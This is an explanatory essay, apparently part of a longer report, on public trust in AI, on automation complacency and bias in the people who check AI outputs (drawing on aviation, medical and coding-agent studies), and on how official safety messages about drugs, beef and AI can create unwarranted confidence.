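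Neither of them has tested their explanation. Morning Consult's data don't show that talk of safety has hurt Anthropic, since net trust in the company rose slightly in the year to April 2026 while seven of the ten leading AI brands lost trust. But if such talk hurts the whole industry, the damage would show up in other companies' scores. Average net trust in AI brands did fall from about 12 in October 2025 to 8.5 in April 2026, but Laughlin notes that this followed news of layoffs, deepfakes and harm to chatbot users, any of which could explain it.

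If Gioino is right, a company could still benefit from advertising safety. Suppose a campaign raises trust in the advertiser by 3 points but also lowers trust in every AI company, including the advertiser, by 2. The advertiser gains 1 point and each rival loses 2, so the advertiser has a reason to continue even though average trust in the industry falls. An experiment could check for this by randomly showing half of viewers an advert about safety and the other half an advert about something else, then asking both groups how much they trust the advertiser and its rivals.

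The comparison with airlines also has limits. An airline can stay quiet about safety without leaving passengers uninformed, because government investigators examine crashes and publish their findings. People have much less independent information about AI, so if companies stopped mentioning risks, the public would lose one of its few sources. Even now, only 13 per cent of Americans surveyed by Morning Consult said AI companies are upfront about the limitations and risks of their products.

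Some evidence supports people's doubts about AI companies' safety adverts. The Future of Life Institute found that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match how those companies behaved commercially or what they wanted from lawmakers. It concluded that stated commitments are an unreliable guide to what companies do about safety. People may therefore be justified in distrusting a safety advert, even if the company behind it is careful.

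An advert could give people better evidence to judge by. If the insurer advertised that its chatbot misses one emergency in ten, and named the outside laboratory that measured this, the advert would certainly remind viewers of danger, but someone with a tight chest would also know to call an ambulance instead of using the chatbot.

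## Automation complacency

The harm an AI system causes depends both on how often it is wrong and on how well its users check its answers. Someone who trusts a chatbot too much because of its brand will still come to little harm if she catches its mistakes.

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its failure rate and the stakes call for. Automation bias is a tendency to go along with a system instead of using one's own judgement. It leads to errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss something the system did not flag. For example, a nurse who reviews a health insurer's chatbot conversations makes an error of commission if she agrees with the chatbot that a patient's chest tightness is indigestion, although his notes point to his heart. If she never opens an urgent conversation because the chatbot failed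 to mark it as urgent, that is an error of omission.

Complacency is about how much she checks, while automation bias is about what she decides. She could read every note carefully and still let the chatbot's confident answer sway her. She could also skip the notes for a month and do no harm, if the chatbot made no mistakes in that time.

People can check automated systems less without being complacent. Few people redo a calculator's sums by hand, and a nurse who rechecked every reminder about opening hours would have less time for patients with chest pain.

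### The 1993 experiment

Psychologists first measured the effects of complacency in a simulated cockpit. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people work at a desktop flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. In the main experiment, participants manually kept the aircraft on target and managed its fuel, while an automated routine monitored the gauges and dealt with malfunctions. Participants had to step in when the routine missed one.

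For some participants the routine's reliability stayed the same throughout, either high (it caught 87.5 per cent of malfunctions) or low (about 56 per cent). For others it switched between the two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability caught about 33 per cent of the routine's failures, compared with 82 per cent for those whose routine changed in reliability.

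The constant groups did about equally badly, so people had stopped watching even a routine that missed nearly half of all malfunctions. If both groups caught exactly a third of what their automation missed, the totals work out as follows:

| Automation | Malfunctions it missed | Share of those that people caught | Malfunctions that nobody caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, high reliability | 12.5% | 33% | 8% |
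| Constant, low reliability | 44% | 33% | 29% |
| Alternating | 28% on average | 82% | 5% |

The routine that alternated between better and worse performance every ten minutes missed more than twice as many malfunctions as the constantly good one, yet fewer malfunctions went undetected by both the routine and the person. The result suggests that people watch a system more closely when its performance visibly changes.

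In a further experiment, participants only had to monitor the gauges. They caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. People therefore missed failures only when other work competed for their attention.

### Attention and the lack of bad news

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) built an explanation on that finding in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. A person with several tasks has to divide her attention, and the task a machine already does is the obvious one to neglect. This is often reasonable at first. But each time she looks away and nothing goes wrong, she has a reason to look away for longer, and she gets no warning that she has gone too far until she misses a failure. She may even look straight at the evidence of a failure without noticing it, because she is thinking about something else.

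In their view, the same lapses of attention contribute to automation bias, so the two problems overlap. Their review found complacency in both experts and beginners, and simple practice did not eliminate it. Automation bias affected both individuals and teams, and neither training nor instructions prevented it.

People's knowledge of a system's limits can fade as they use it. *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023) describes a small experiment in which 15 first-time users of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, read the relevant part of the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. Their understanding of the system came to leave out limits they had read about but never met on the road. Users may lose sight of a warning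 under a chat window in the same way.

### How a better system can let more errors through

The number of errors that reach the world is the number of outputs, times the system's error rate, times the share of errors that users miss. Here are two invented systems that each produce 10,000 outputs:

| | Older system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 5% | 2% |
| Errors made | 500 | 200 |
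| Share that users catch | 80% | 40% |
| Errors caught | 400 | 80 |
| Errors that get through | 100 | 120 |

The newer system makes 60 per cent fewer errors, but 20 per cent more errors go uncaught because users catch half as large a share of them as they did with the old system. Users would need to catch at least 50 per cent of the newer system's errors for no more to go uncaught than before.

This reversal can happen only if people were already checking well. If users of the older system had caught just half of its errors, 250 would have got through, which is more than the 200 the newer system makes in total. In general, when the error rate falls from p₁ to p₂, more errors can get through only if users were catching more than 1 − p₂/p₁ of the older system's errors. That threshold is 60 per cent in this example and 90 per cent for a tenfold improvement. Complacency is therefore most likely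 to cancel out a modest improvement in a field with careful checkers, such as medicine or aviation.

The two usual measures would not show that more errors were getting past users. A test of the system alone would show accuracy rising from 95 to 98 per cent. A survey would probably show trust rising too, and an analyst who compared the two would call the extra trust well calibrated. Somebody would also have to measure how many errors users catch, for example by planting known errors in their work. Airports do this by projecting images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage.

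A fall in the share of errors that users catch doesn't prove that they have become complacent, because the remaining errors may be harder to spot. Suppose that 400 of the older system's 500 errors were obvious and users caught them all, while the other 100 were subtle and users caught none. If developers then fix 300 of the obvious errors, users will catch 100 of the remaining 200. The share caught has dropped from 80 to 50 per cent, although users are as attentive as before and the same 100 errors get through.

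People can also have good reason to check less, as with the recipe whose mistakes cost less than checking it. Say that a check costs £1 and catches 80 per cent of errors, and that each error that gets through costs £30:

| Average cost per output | 5% error rate | 2% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| With a check | £1.30 | £1.12 |
| Without a check | £1.50 | £0.60 |

Users should check the older system and stop checking the newer one. The errors that get through then double from 100 to 200, but the total cost falls from £13,000 to £6,000. Stopping the checks is not complacency, as long as the people who save the time also bear the losses. A hospital can't use this defence if it saves staff time while its patients suffer the errors.

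### Doctors who receive wrong advice

The best recent evidence on how people handle bad AI advice comes from medicine, because researchers there can plant errors and ask experts for the right answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

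| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly after a right suggestion | Rated correctly after a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of these cases right. The table compares wrong suggestions with right ones, not with no suggestion, so some of the gap could exist because the right suggestions helped. The radiologists were also reading for an experiment, with no patient waiting for the result.

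Language models pose the same problem, but their mistakes can be more persuasive because the models can write several fluent paragraphs supporting them. In a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 physicians diagnosed six fictitious cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's suggestions. One group saw suggestions without errors, while the other saw suggestions into which the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors for three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70 per cent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, and all participants had completed a 20-hour course in using AI.

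After statistical adjustment, physicians in the group shown errors scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning. If the whole loss came from the three faulty cases, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. The physicians showed substantial automation bias even after a 20-hour course, though the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a follow-up trial that tested a remedy. In it, 72 physicians with AI training each assessed six cases, again with errors in three of ChatGPT's suggestions. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a score and a traffic light for each suggestion. The traffic light was based on ratings from three other language models from different families. The physicians who saw this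 information scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The traffic light probably helped by pointing physicians to specific doubtful answers, which a general warning can't do, but the trial did not test it separately from the accuracy figure. The light also gives physicians another automated system to rely on. If all the models make the same mistake, the light will be green, and a physician who has learned to trust it may check less than she would have without it.

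Agreeing with a wrong suggestion is not always automation bias. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors carried out 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses in a randomly selected portion of the consultations, and ran in the background, hidden from the doctors, in the rest.

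When the assistant was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestions gave the same wrong diagnosis 56 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for doctors who couldn't. Much of the agreement would therefore have happened anyway, because a case that misleads an AI often misleads a doctor too. The 17-point difference could be due to chance. Across all the cases, doctors could list up to three diagnoses, and the assistant raised the share of lists that included the right one from 62 to 75 per cent, so it did more good than harm here. The cases were deliberately difficult, the unassisted doctors could not look anything up, and one of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

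Evidence from real clinics is more limited. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a chatbot prepared assessments of real patients for specialists. A computer could barely tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. The researchers take this as compelling evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's assessments. But if the chatbot mostly wrote what a doctor would have written anyway, the notes would look similar even if doctors had copied from it. The comparison also doesn't isolate the cases in which the chatbot was wrong, which are the ones that matter for automation bias.

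### When people lose the ability to check

Relying on AI may also weaken the skills people need to check it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The centres still did some colonoscopies without the tool, so the researchers could compare unassisted performance before and after its introduction.

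| Colonoscopies without AI | Patients | Patients with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before the tool arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after | 648 | 22.4% |

The drop of six percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) means endoscopists found adenomas in about a fifth fewer patients. They had no AI to rely on during these procedures, so this isn't complacency in the strict sense. They may have lost some skill, or the habit of searching the whole screen for themselves.

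The tool may not be the cause, though. The study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so those examined later may have had fewer adenomas to find. The centres also did many more colonoscopies after the tool arrived, and critics have suggested that the endoscopists were more tired. A trial that gave the tool to a random half of endoscopists and then tested all of them without it would provide clearer evidence. If the effect is real, it undermines the usual reassurance that a doctor will catch the AI's mistakes.

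### Supervising coding agents

Programmers increasingly supervise agents, AI systems that edit files and run commands over many steps. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people oversee its coding agent, Claude Code. Users can approve each action before the agent takes it, or let it act without approval and interrupt it when something looks wrong.

| | New users | Experienced users |
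|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts | 5% | 9% |

Experienced users look complacent if we consider only the first row. The second row suggests that many of them have switched from approving every step to watching the work and intervening. That could well be an improvement, because someone who clicks "approve" a hundred times a day may stop reading what she approves.

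But the rise in interruptions doesn't prove that experienced users catch more mistakes. New users can refuse an action when the agent asks for approval, so they have less need to interrupt. People also interrupt to add information or because they have changed their minds. Experienced users may differ from people who gave up on the agent, and they may set it harder tasks. To find out who catches more mistakes, Anthropic would need to know how many of the agent's errors each group missed, which counts of approvals and interruptions don't measure.

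### How much checking is enough?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who study how people supervise machines, objected in 2000 that a missed failure does not prove complacency. Someone with several things to watch can't look at them all at once, so even an ideal observer will miss some signals. Suppose a pilot's other duties allow her to look at a gauge once a minute, and a fault shows on it for 20 seconds. She will miss two faults in three even if she does her job perfectly. To call her complacent, a researcher has to show that she looked less often than she should have.

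The objection applies to the 1993 experiment, which counted missed failures but did not establish how often participants should have looked. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tried to address this by calculating the best way to divide attention in a similar flight simulation. The best division was the same however reliable the automation was. Data from an earlier experiment showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others, which is consistent with complacency. But they became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made them less efficient.

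Other researchers have chosen tasks in which the right amount of checking is easier to define. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) gave people a diagnostic aid for a simulated life-support system and worked out which readings a person would need to check to confirm each diagnosis. Participants checked too few of them, which is direct evidence of complacency. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked more. Parasuraman and Manzey accept part of the objection, since their definition requires monitoring to fall below some standard. The objection therefore holds against studies that only count misses, but not against the idea of complacency itself.

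Such a standard is harder to set for everyday chatbots because users seldom know the error rate. A woman who doesn't check a chatbot's reply about ibuprofen may seem complacent to someone who has seen its test results, but she may be acting reasonably given what she knows.

### Blaming the user

Calling operators complacent also implies that they are at fault. Moray and Inagaki, quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, write that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design". Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, had already argued that automation can add to its operators' problems. Designers automate the routine work and leave an operator responsible for whatever goes wrong, so she has to stay alert through long uneventful periods and then deal with the hardest cases.

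Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, treat complacency as folk psychology. They argue that the concept replaces one vague label with another, that no evidence could refute it, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant to cover. An investigator who writes that a crash happened because the pilot was complacent may have said little more than that the pilot missed something. Dekker and Hollnagel would rather study what people do than guess at their states of mind.

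Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that experiments can and do test concepts such as complacency. For example, the 1993 experiment could have found no difference between constant and variable automation, which would have counted against the theory. But they were defending the concept as a research tool, and an accident report that infers complacency from the accident alone is still open to the criticism they were answering.

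The evidence mostly supports the critics on blame. If the same kinds of people catch failures easily when monitoring is their only task, but miss most of them when they have two other jobs, workload explains the misses better than character does. Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that experts are affected too, and that instructions do not prevent automation bias, also supports this explanation. A company that sells an AI system on the understanding that users will check every answer should therefore have to show that they can. The traffic-light trial suggests that the company can also help them do so.

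### Do people who distrust AI check it more?

Low public trust would at least protect people from bad advice if it led them to check what an AI tells them. The evidence that it does is mixed, and little of it measures checking directly. As described earlier, people who report less willingness to rely on an AI do follow its advice somewhat less often. But a person who rejects advice without checking it loses good answers along with bad ones. In the experiments on flattery, people trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them about as much. In the 1993 study that Lee and See describe, people who scored lower for complacency on a questionnaire caught fewer of the automation's failures.

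*Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviews six studies of AI advice in risky or uncertain situations. In one, people's trust ratings fell by more than their reliance on the AI did after they saw it make errors. In another, higher risk lowered people's stated trust more than it lowered their reliance. The other four did not directly measure whether people changed their behaviour after errors, so only two experiments support this pattern. The pattern also concerns changes in trust, and people who have always distrusted AI might behave differently.

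People who distrust an AI system may still not check its output, partly because checking takes time, knowledge and another source of information. Tomás, for example, doubted the insurer's chatbot but had no other source to check it against. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites research in which people deferred to an algorithm more when its output was harder to verify.

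## Government safety messages and unwarranted confidence

Someone who believes the government has already checked an AI system has less reason to check its answers herself. If the official check was narrow or is out of date, a safety message could do harm even when every word of it is true. This worry rests on four claims:

- People treat official statements as strong evidence that something is safe.
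- They take those statements to cover more than officials checked.
- They act on this impression, for example by taking less care.
- The impression lasts after the evidence has gone out of date.

Each claim could be false. People might ignore what officials say, or they might be misled but not act on the false impression, in which case it would do little damage. Governments have only recently begun issuing safety messages about AI, so the best tests of these claims come from messages about medicines and food.

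### What people think drug approval means

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the US. Approval typically means the FDA judges that a drug's benefits outweigh its harms. It does not necessarily mean that the benefit is large or that anyone knows all the serious side effects, according to Medical Xpress' *U.S. public may not be aware of important uncertainties about drug benefits* (2011).

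Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, two doctors who study how people understand medical evidence, tested what the public knows about FDA drug approval by asking 2,944 American adults four true-or-false questions. HealthDay's *Many Mistakenly Believe FDA OKs Only Safe, Effective Drugs* reports that 39 per cent wrongly believed the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs, and 25 per cent wrongly believed it approves only drugs without serious side effects. Most people avoided each mistake, though some of them will have guessed because the questions were true-or-false.

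Health professionals also misunderstand what FDA drug approval means. *What Do Doctors Know About FDA Drug Approval Standards* (Deak, 2016) describes a national survey of 692 physicians that found major gaps in their understanding. *Pharmacists' Knowledge and Perceptions of FDA Approval Standards* reports that 91 per cent of participating pharmacists knew that approval typically means benefits outweigh harms, but 83 per cent wrongly thought the FDA requires results to be clinically significant, statistically significant or both. Fewer than one in ten of the pharmacists contacted took part, so the exact figures may not hold for the whole profession.

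Interviews with patients had more mixed results. In *Patient Perspectives on Approval Speed vs Evidentiary Certainty*, almost all participants knew that the FDA approves new cancer drugs, but few knew it has several routes to approval. Some thought an approved drug must be "better than the standard of care", which approval does not guarantee. Others were sceptical, and one said that approval did not mean a drug would be right for them.

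Patients may also not know that officials disagreed about a drug. *The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) describes a high-dose version of donepezil, a dementia drug. The FDA's own medical and statistical reviewers recommended against approving it because it had not met the agreed standard for a meaningful benefit. The FDA approved it anyway, and the label did not mention the reviewers' advice. Many doctors and patients assume that the FDA writes drug labels, but manufacturers write them and the FDA reviews them. The agency does publish its reviewers' reports, but these typically run to hundreds of pages, so in the lens model's terms, the best cue is available but few people detect it.

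There is good evidence that a large minority of the public reads too much into official approval of medicines. Drug approval is a demanding process, usually based on at least two large randomised trials. If people overestimate what that process shows, they could easily overestimate what a few weeks of tests on a chatbot show.

### The word "breakthrough"

Since 2012 the FDA has been able to call a drug a "breakthrough" if it treats a serious condition and preliminary evidence suggests it may be substantially better than existing treatments. To most people the word means a definite advance. Medical Xpress' *Word 'breakthrough' dramatically affects perceptions of a new drug's effectiveness* (2015) describes an experiment in which Schwartz, Woloshin and two colleagues tested how the word affects people's perceptions of a drug.

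In one study, 597 people each read one of five descriptions of a recently approved lung cancer drug. The FDA had approved it conditionally because it shrank tumours, which does not prove that patients live longer. One description gave only the facts, including that the drug met the criteria for a breakthrough. Another added the word "breakthrough", and a third added "promising".

| | Facts only | With "breakthrough" or "promising" |
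|---|---|---|
| Thought the drug "very" or "completely" effective | 11% | 23% and 25% |
| Thought the evidence "strong" or "extremely strong" | 43% | 59% and 63% |

Medical Xpress and AJMC's *Dissecting the Patient Perception of FDA's Breakthrough Designation* differ on which word produced which figures, but the two words had almost the same effect. Participants also chose between two drugs for a potentially deadly condition, one described as a "breakthrough" and the other as meeting the breakthrough criteria. The two descriptions amount to the same thing, but 92 per cent of participants chose the "breakthrough".

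These results show that a single word in an official announcement can change how people judge evidence. They give weaker support to the idea that people defer to officials. "Promising" is not an official designation, yet it had about the same effect as "breakthrough", so people may have responded to the enthusiasm rather than to the FDA's authority. Every participant read about an approved drug, so the experiment did not measure the effect of approval itself. Each group had only about 120 people, so the true effect of either word on the effectiveness ratings could be several points larger or much smaller.

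The remaining two descriptions added an explanation based on language the FDA requires on labels for professionals. Without the explanation, 31 per cent of people who read "breakthrough" wrongly believed that the drug had been "proven to save lives". The figure was 16 per cent when the explanation said "may be contingent" and 10 per cent when it said "is contingent". The six-point difference between the two versions could be due to chance, but both reduced the misunderstanding by about half or more.

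### Do explanations change what people choose?

Schwartz and Woloshin's 2011 study also included a randomised trial in which participants imagined choosing between two cholesterol drugs. The FDA had approved one because it reduced heart attacks and the other only because it lowered cholesterol, which does not always prevent heart attacks. Participants also chose between a new heartburn drug and an equally effective one that had been on the market for eight years. A longer record is an advantage because rare side effects take time to appear.

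A control group got no explanation. A second group got a short one, such as "It takes time to establish the safety of new drugs". A third group got advice about which kind of drug to ask for.

| Response | No explanation | Explanation | Explanation or advice on what to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the drug that reduced heart attacks | 59% | 71% | 71% |
| Chose the older heartburn drug | 34% | 53% | 53% |
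| Thought the older heartburn drug was safer | 31% | 45% | 46% |
| Would ask for the heart attack drug if their doctor recommended the other | 49% | 58% | 61% |

An explanation of a sentence or two shifted choices by 12 points in one case and 19 in the other. Telling people what to ask for added almost nothing, and Global Family Doctor's *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public* quotes the researchers' conclusion that explanations worked as well without advice as with it. People can apparently use information about uncertainty when they have it.

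The trial supports the claim that misunderstanding affects behaviour, but only indirectly. Participants chose between imaginary drugs, whereas a real patient may simply take what her doctor recommends. Real sales figures are consistent with the trial. Sales of the painkiller Vioxx had reached $2.4 billion by 2003, before its maker withdrew it because of a link with heart attacks. Schwartz and Woloshin suggest that people might have been less keen on it if they had known to look for a longer safety record. That is plausible, although advertising and doctors' habits also contribute to drug sales.

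These explanations seem to have worked better than the warning labels on flattering chatbots, which slightly lowered trust but didn't clearly reduce the chatbots' influence. One likely reason is that the drug explanations gave people a way to tell two products apart, which a general warning about flattery does not do.

### Reassurance about British beef

In the 1980s, British cattle began to die of bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a brain disease known as mad cow disease. In 1989 the government banned the riskiest parts of the carcass from human food, and ministers assured the public that beef was safe. In May 1990, soon after news that a cat had died of a similar disease, the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a beefburger in front of cameras.

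On 20 March 1996 the government announced that people had probably caught BSE, in the form of a new and fatal brain disease. The BSE Inquiry's *Findings and Conclusions* (2000) reported that over 80 people had died or were thought to be dying, most of them young.

The inquiry found that the government had not lied. Ministers and officials believed the risk to people was remote and were preoccupied with preventing an alarmist over-reaction. But they did not tell the public or the people enforcing the precautions that humans might be at risk. The inquiry called the campaign of reassurance a mistake.

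Reassurance may also have weakened the precautions that justified it. Beef was safer only if slaughterhouses removed the banned parts, and the inquiry found that the government had not always implemented or enforced its measures adequately. It concluded that many people's belief that BSE did not threaten human life had affected how rigorously this was done. Similarly, a hospital might skip its own checks on a chatbot because a government institute had tested the model.

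After the announcement, the public felt betrayed and trusted official statements about risk less. People who trusted too much can therefore end up trusting too little, and they may then ignore true statements.

BSE is the best support here for the claim that an impression of safety can outlast the evidence, but it is one case, and the inquiry wrote with hindsight. None of the drug experiments can show whether such impressions last, because they measured people's impressions only once. The BSE case also does not show how many people ate beef because of ministers' statements, since some would have eaten it anyway.

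### What official messages about AI certify

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that companies should have: controls that monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee that oversees the other three.

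The accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists these:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Make public a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
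| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping its promises |

These promises are voluntary, and Stan notes that no date is set for the auditors to finish their work. On 1 January 2027 a company could truthfully announce that it had met every deadline so far, even if no auditor had examined anything. The auditors may also start work before minimum standards exist to audit against.

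The accord does not define who counts as an auditor or what makes one independent, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the gap is real. A company could hire a firm that had helped design the controls, or limit the audit to a few of them, and customers might mistake a narrow finding for a broad endorsement.

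Even an honest announcement would not help people choose between the signatories, because all six have made the same promises. They include Anthropic and SpaceX, whose AI arm, xAI, scored far lower than Anthropic in the Future of Life Institute's index. If every signatory hires an auditor, having one does not show which company is safer, though the auditors' findings could if the companies published them.

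Some participants have presented the accord partly as a way to raise confidence. At the signing, Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements.

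Governments also test some models themselves. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give a US government institute access to major new models before and after release. That November, the US institute and AISI, its British counterpart, published a joint evaluation of an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about four weeks after Anthropic released the model. They called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources.

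*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British government's founding document for the institute, states that the institute is not a regulator and that its evaluations do not aim to designate any AI system as "safe". But a newspaper that reports "Government tests new AI model" may leave out both points.

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to carry the CE mark that already appears on toys and kettles. The mark is the provider's declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements, and does not mean that EU officials have tested it. Providers assess their own systems for most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including recruitment, but some biometric systems need an outside assessor. A general-purpose chatbot does not need the mark merely because millions of people use it.

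| Signal | What it tells people | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A company has met the accord's December deadlines | It has a safety team, an auditor and a plan for controls | What the auditor will find, and how often its models cause harm |
| US or British officials tested a model before release | Officials examined one version for certain dangers | Whether it is safe for other uses, or after an update |
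| A high-risk system has a CE mark | The provider declares that it meets legal requirements | In many cases, whether any outsider checked |

The difference between "tested" and "passed" can matter a great deal. Suppose half of all AI systems are dangerous, and a government test fails 80 per cent of the dangerous ones and, by mistake, 5 per cent of the safe ones. The chance that a system that passed is safe is:

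(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 83 per cent

But if the government tests every system and announces only that it tested them, the chance that a given system is safe remains 50 per cent. Someone who takes "tested" to mean "passed" will be 33 percentage points too confident. If developers of dangerous systems tended to refuse tests, being tested would be some evidence of safety, but much weaker evidence than passing.

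### Trustworthy or merely acceptable?

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) argue that the EU is overselling what its rules can do. The EU presents the Act as a way to promote trustworthy AI, but in practice the Act treats a system as trustworthy if its risks are acceptable, which they consider a simplistic idea of trust. They warn that the EU may fail to produce trust, and that people's actual trust may not match the trustworthiness of the systems they encounter.

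A system can pose an acceptable risk without being trustworthy to everyone it affects. A regulator deciding whether a risk is acceptable weighs harms against benefits for society as a whole, whereas a patient wants to know how well the system will work for someone like her. A skin-cancer system that is less accurate on dark skin might be acceptable on average, but a dark-skinned patient could still have good reason not to rely on it.

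The EU could reply that regulators have to set a threshold somewhere, and that a system that meets it deserves more trust than one that doesn't. That is fair if providers apply the rules honestly, but it doesn't justify the word "trustworthy". A mark that said "meets the legal minimum" would make the same check sound less impressive.

### Does official backing raise trust in AI?

In the international surveys, people who are confident in AI regulation also tend to trust AI more. This does not show that regulation raises trust, because people who already like AI may assume that someone is overseeing it. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly choosing who hears about an official check. Experiments on private certificates have given mixed results. A government's approval might raise trust more than a private certificate does, because a government can ban a product, or less, because many people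 dislike the government.

To test whether government safety messages make people complacent, researchers could describe the same medical chatbot to four randomly assigned groups. They would tell the first group nothing about government, the second that the law regulates the chatbot, the third that officials had tested it, and the fourth that it had passed a test for emergencies. They would then ask each group how often they think the chatbot fails and give them some of its answers, including wrong ones, to act on. If the "tested" group caught fewer errors than the group told nothing, the message would have caused complacency. If its members reported more trust but were just as careful, there would be much less reason to worry.

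It would also help to know what people already assume. Pollsters tend to ask whether people want governments to test AI, not whether they think it already happens. Schwartz and Woloshin's true-or-false questions would be easy to adapt:

- US law requires the government to approve every chatbot before the public can use it.
- A CE mark on an AI system means that EU officials have tested it.
- When the UK's AI Security Institute tests a model, it certifies that the model is safe.

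All three statements are false. If 39 per cent of people believed one of them, the same share that overestimated drug approval, they would be relying on a check that does not exist. A government could encourage that mistake by talking about AI safety often, even if everything it said was true.

### When people distrust the government

The main objection to the worry that government safety messages create false confidence is that people won't be reassured by a government they don't believe. The US federal government had a net trust score of −28 for using AI responsibly in Morning Consult's May 2026 survey. A federal message praising an AI product might have no effect on trust in that product, or might lower it.

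This objection has some force in the US, but a negative score still leaves many people who do trust the government. Ipsos found that 31 per cent of Americans trusted it to regulate AI responsibly, which is roughly 80 million adults. A message can also affect people in opposite ways. Suppose that 35 per cent of a population trust the government and a message raises their trust in a chatbot by 10 points, while the other 65 per cent react against it and their trust falls by 5:

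0.35 × 10 − 0.65 × 5 = +0.25 points

The message would have made more than a third of the public noticeably more confident and the rest less confident, without teaching either group anything about the chatbot. Because these changes would cancel out, a pollster who looked only at the average would report that the message had no effect.

People may also distrust politicians but believe a specialist agency. The Morning Consult question was about the federal government's own use of AI, so a low score does not show that people would dismiss a test result from government scientists.

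The objection is even weaker in Singapore and Indonesia, where large majorities trust their governments to regulate AI, according to Ipsos. Some of that trust may be warranted if those governments regulate well. But an exaggerated safety message would also have more influence there than in the US. A government can mislead people even while sincerely trying to inform them, as Britain's did before 1996.

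Distrust is also harmful, because people who dismiss every official statement will dismiss accurate ones too. If a government institute found that one chatbot missed far more heart attacks than another, a public that never believed the institute would not learn from the finding.

### How to word a safety message

Officials may fear that admitting a product's drawbacks will put people off. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust*. In preregistered experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes, they compared vague messages about a vaccine with messages that openly described its good or bad features.

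Openness about the vaccine's bad features made people less willing to take it, but it sustained trust in the health authorities better than vague reassurance did. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to take the vaccine, and it left them more inclined to believe conspiracy theories. The experiments measured only immediate reactions, so they can't show whether the trust would have lasted.

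Lower uptake of a life-saving vaccine is a serious harm, but whether lower use of an AI system is harmful depends on the system. If a chatbot misses one emergency in ten, a message that leads fewer people to consult it about chest pain is useful. If the chatbot is better than any other help its users could get, the same fall in use would be a loss.

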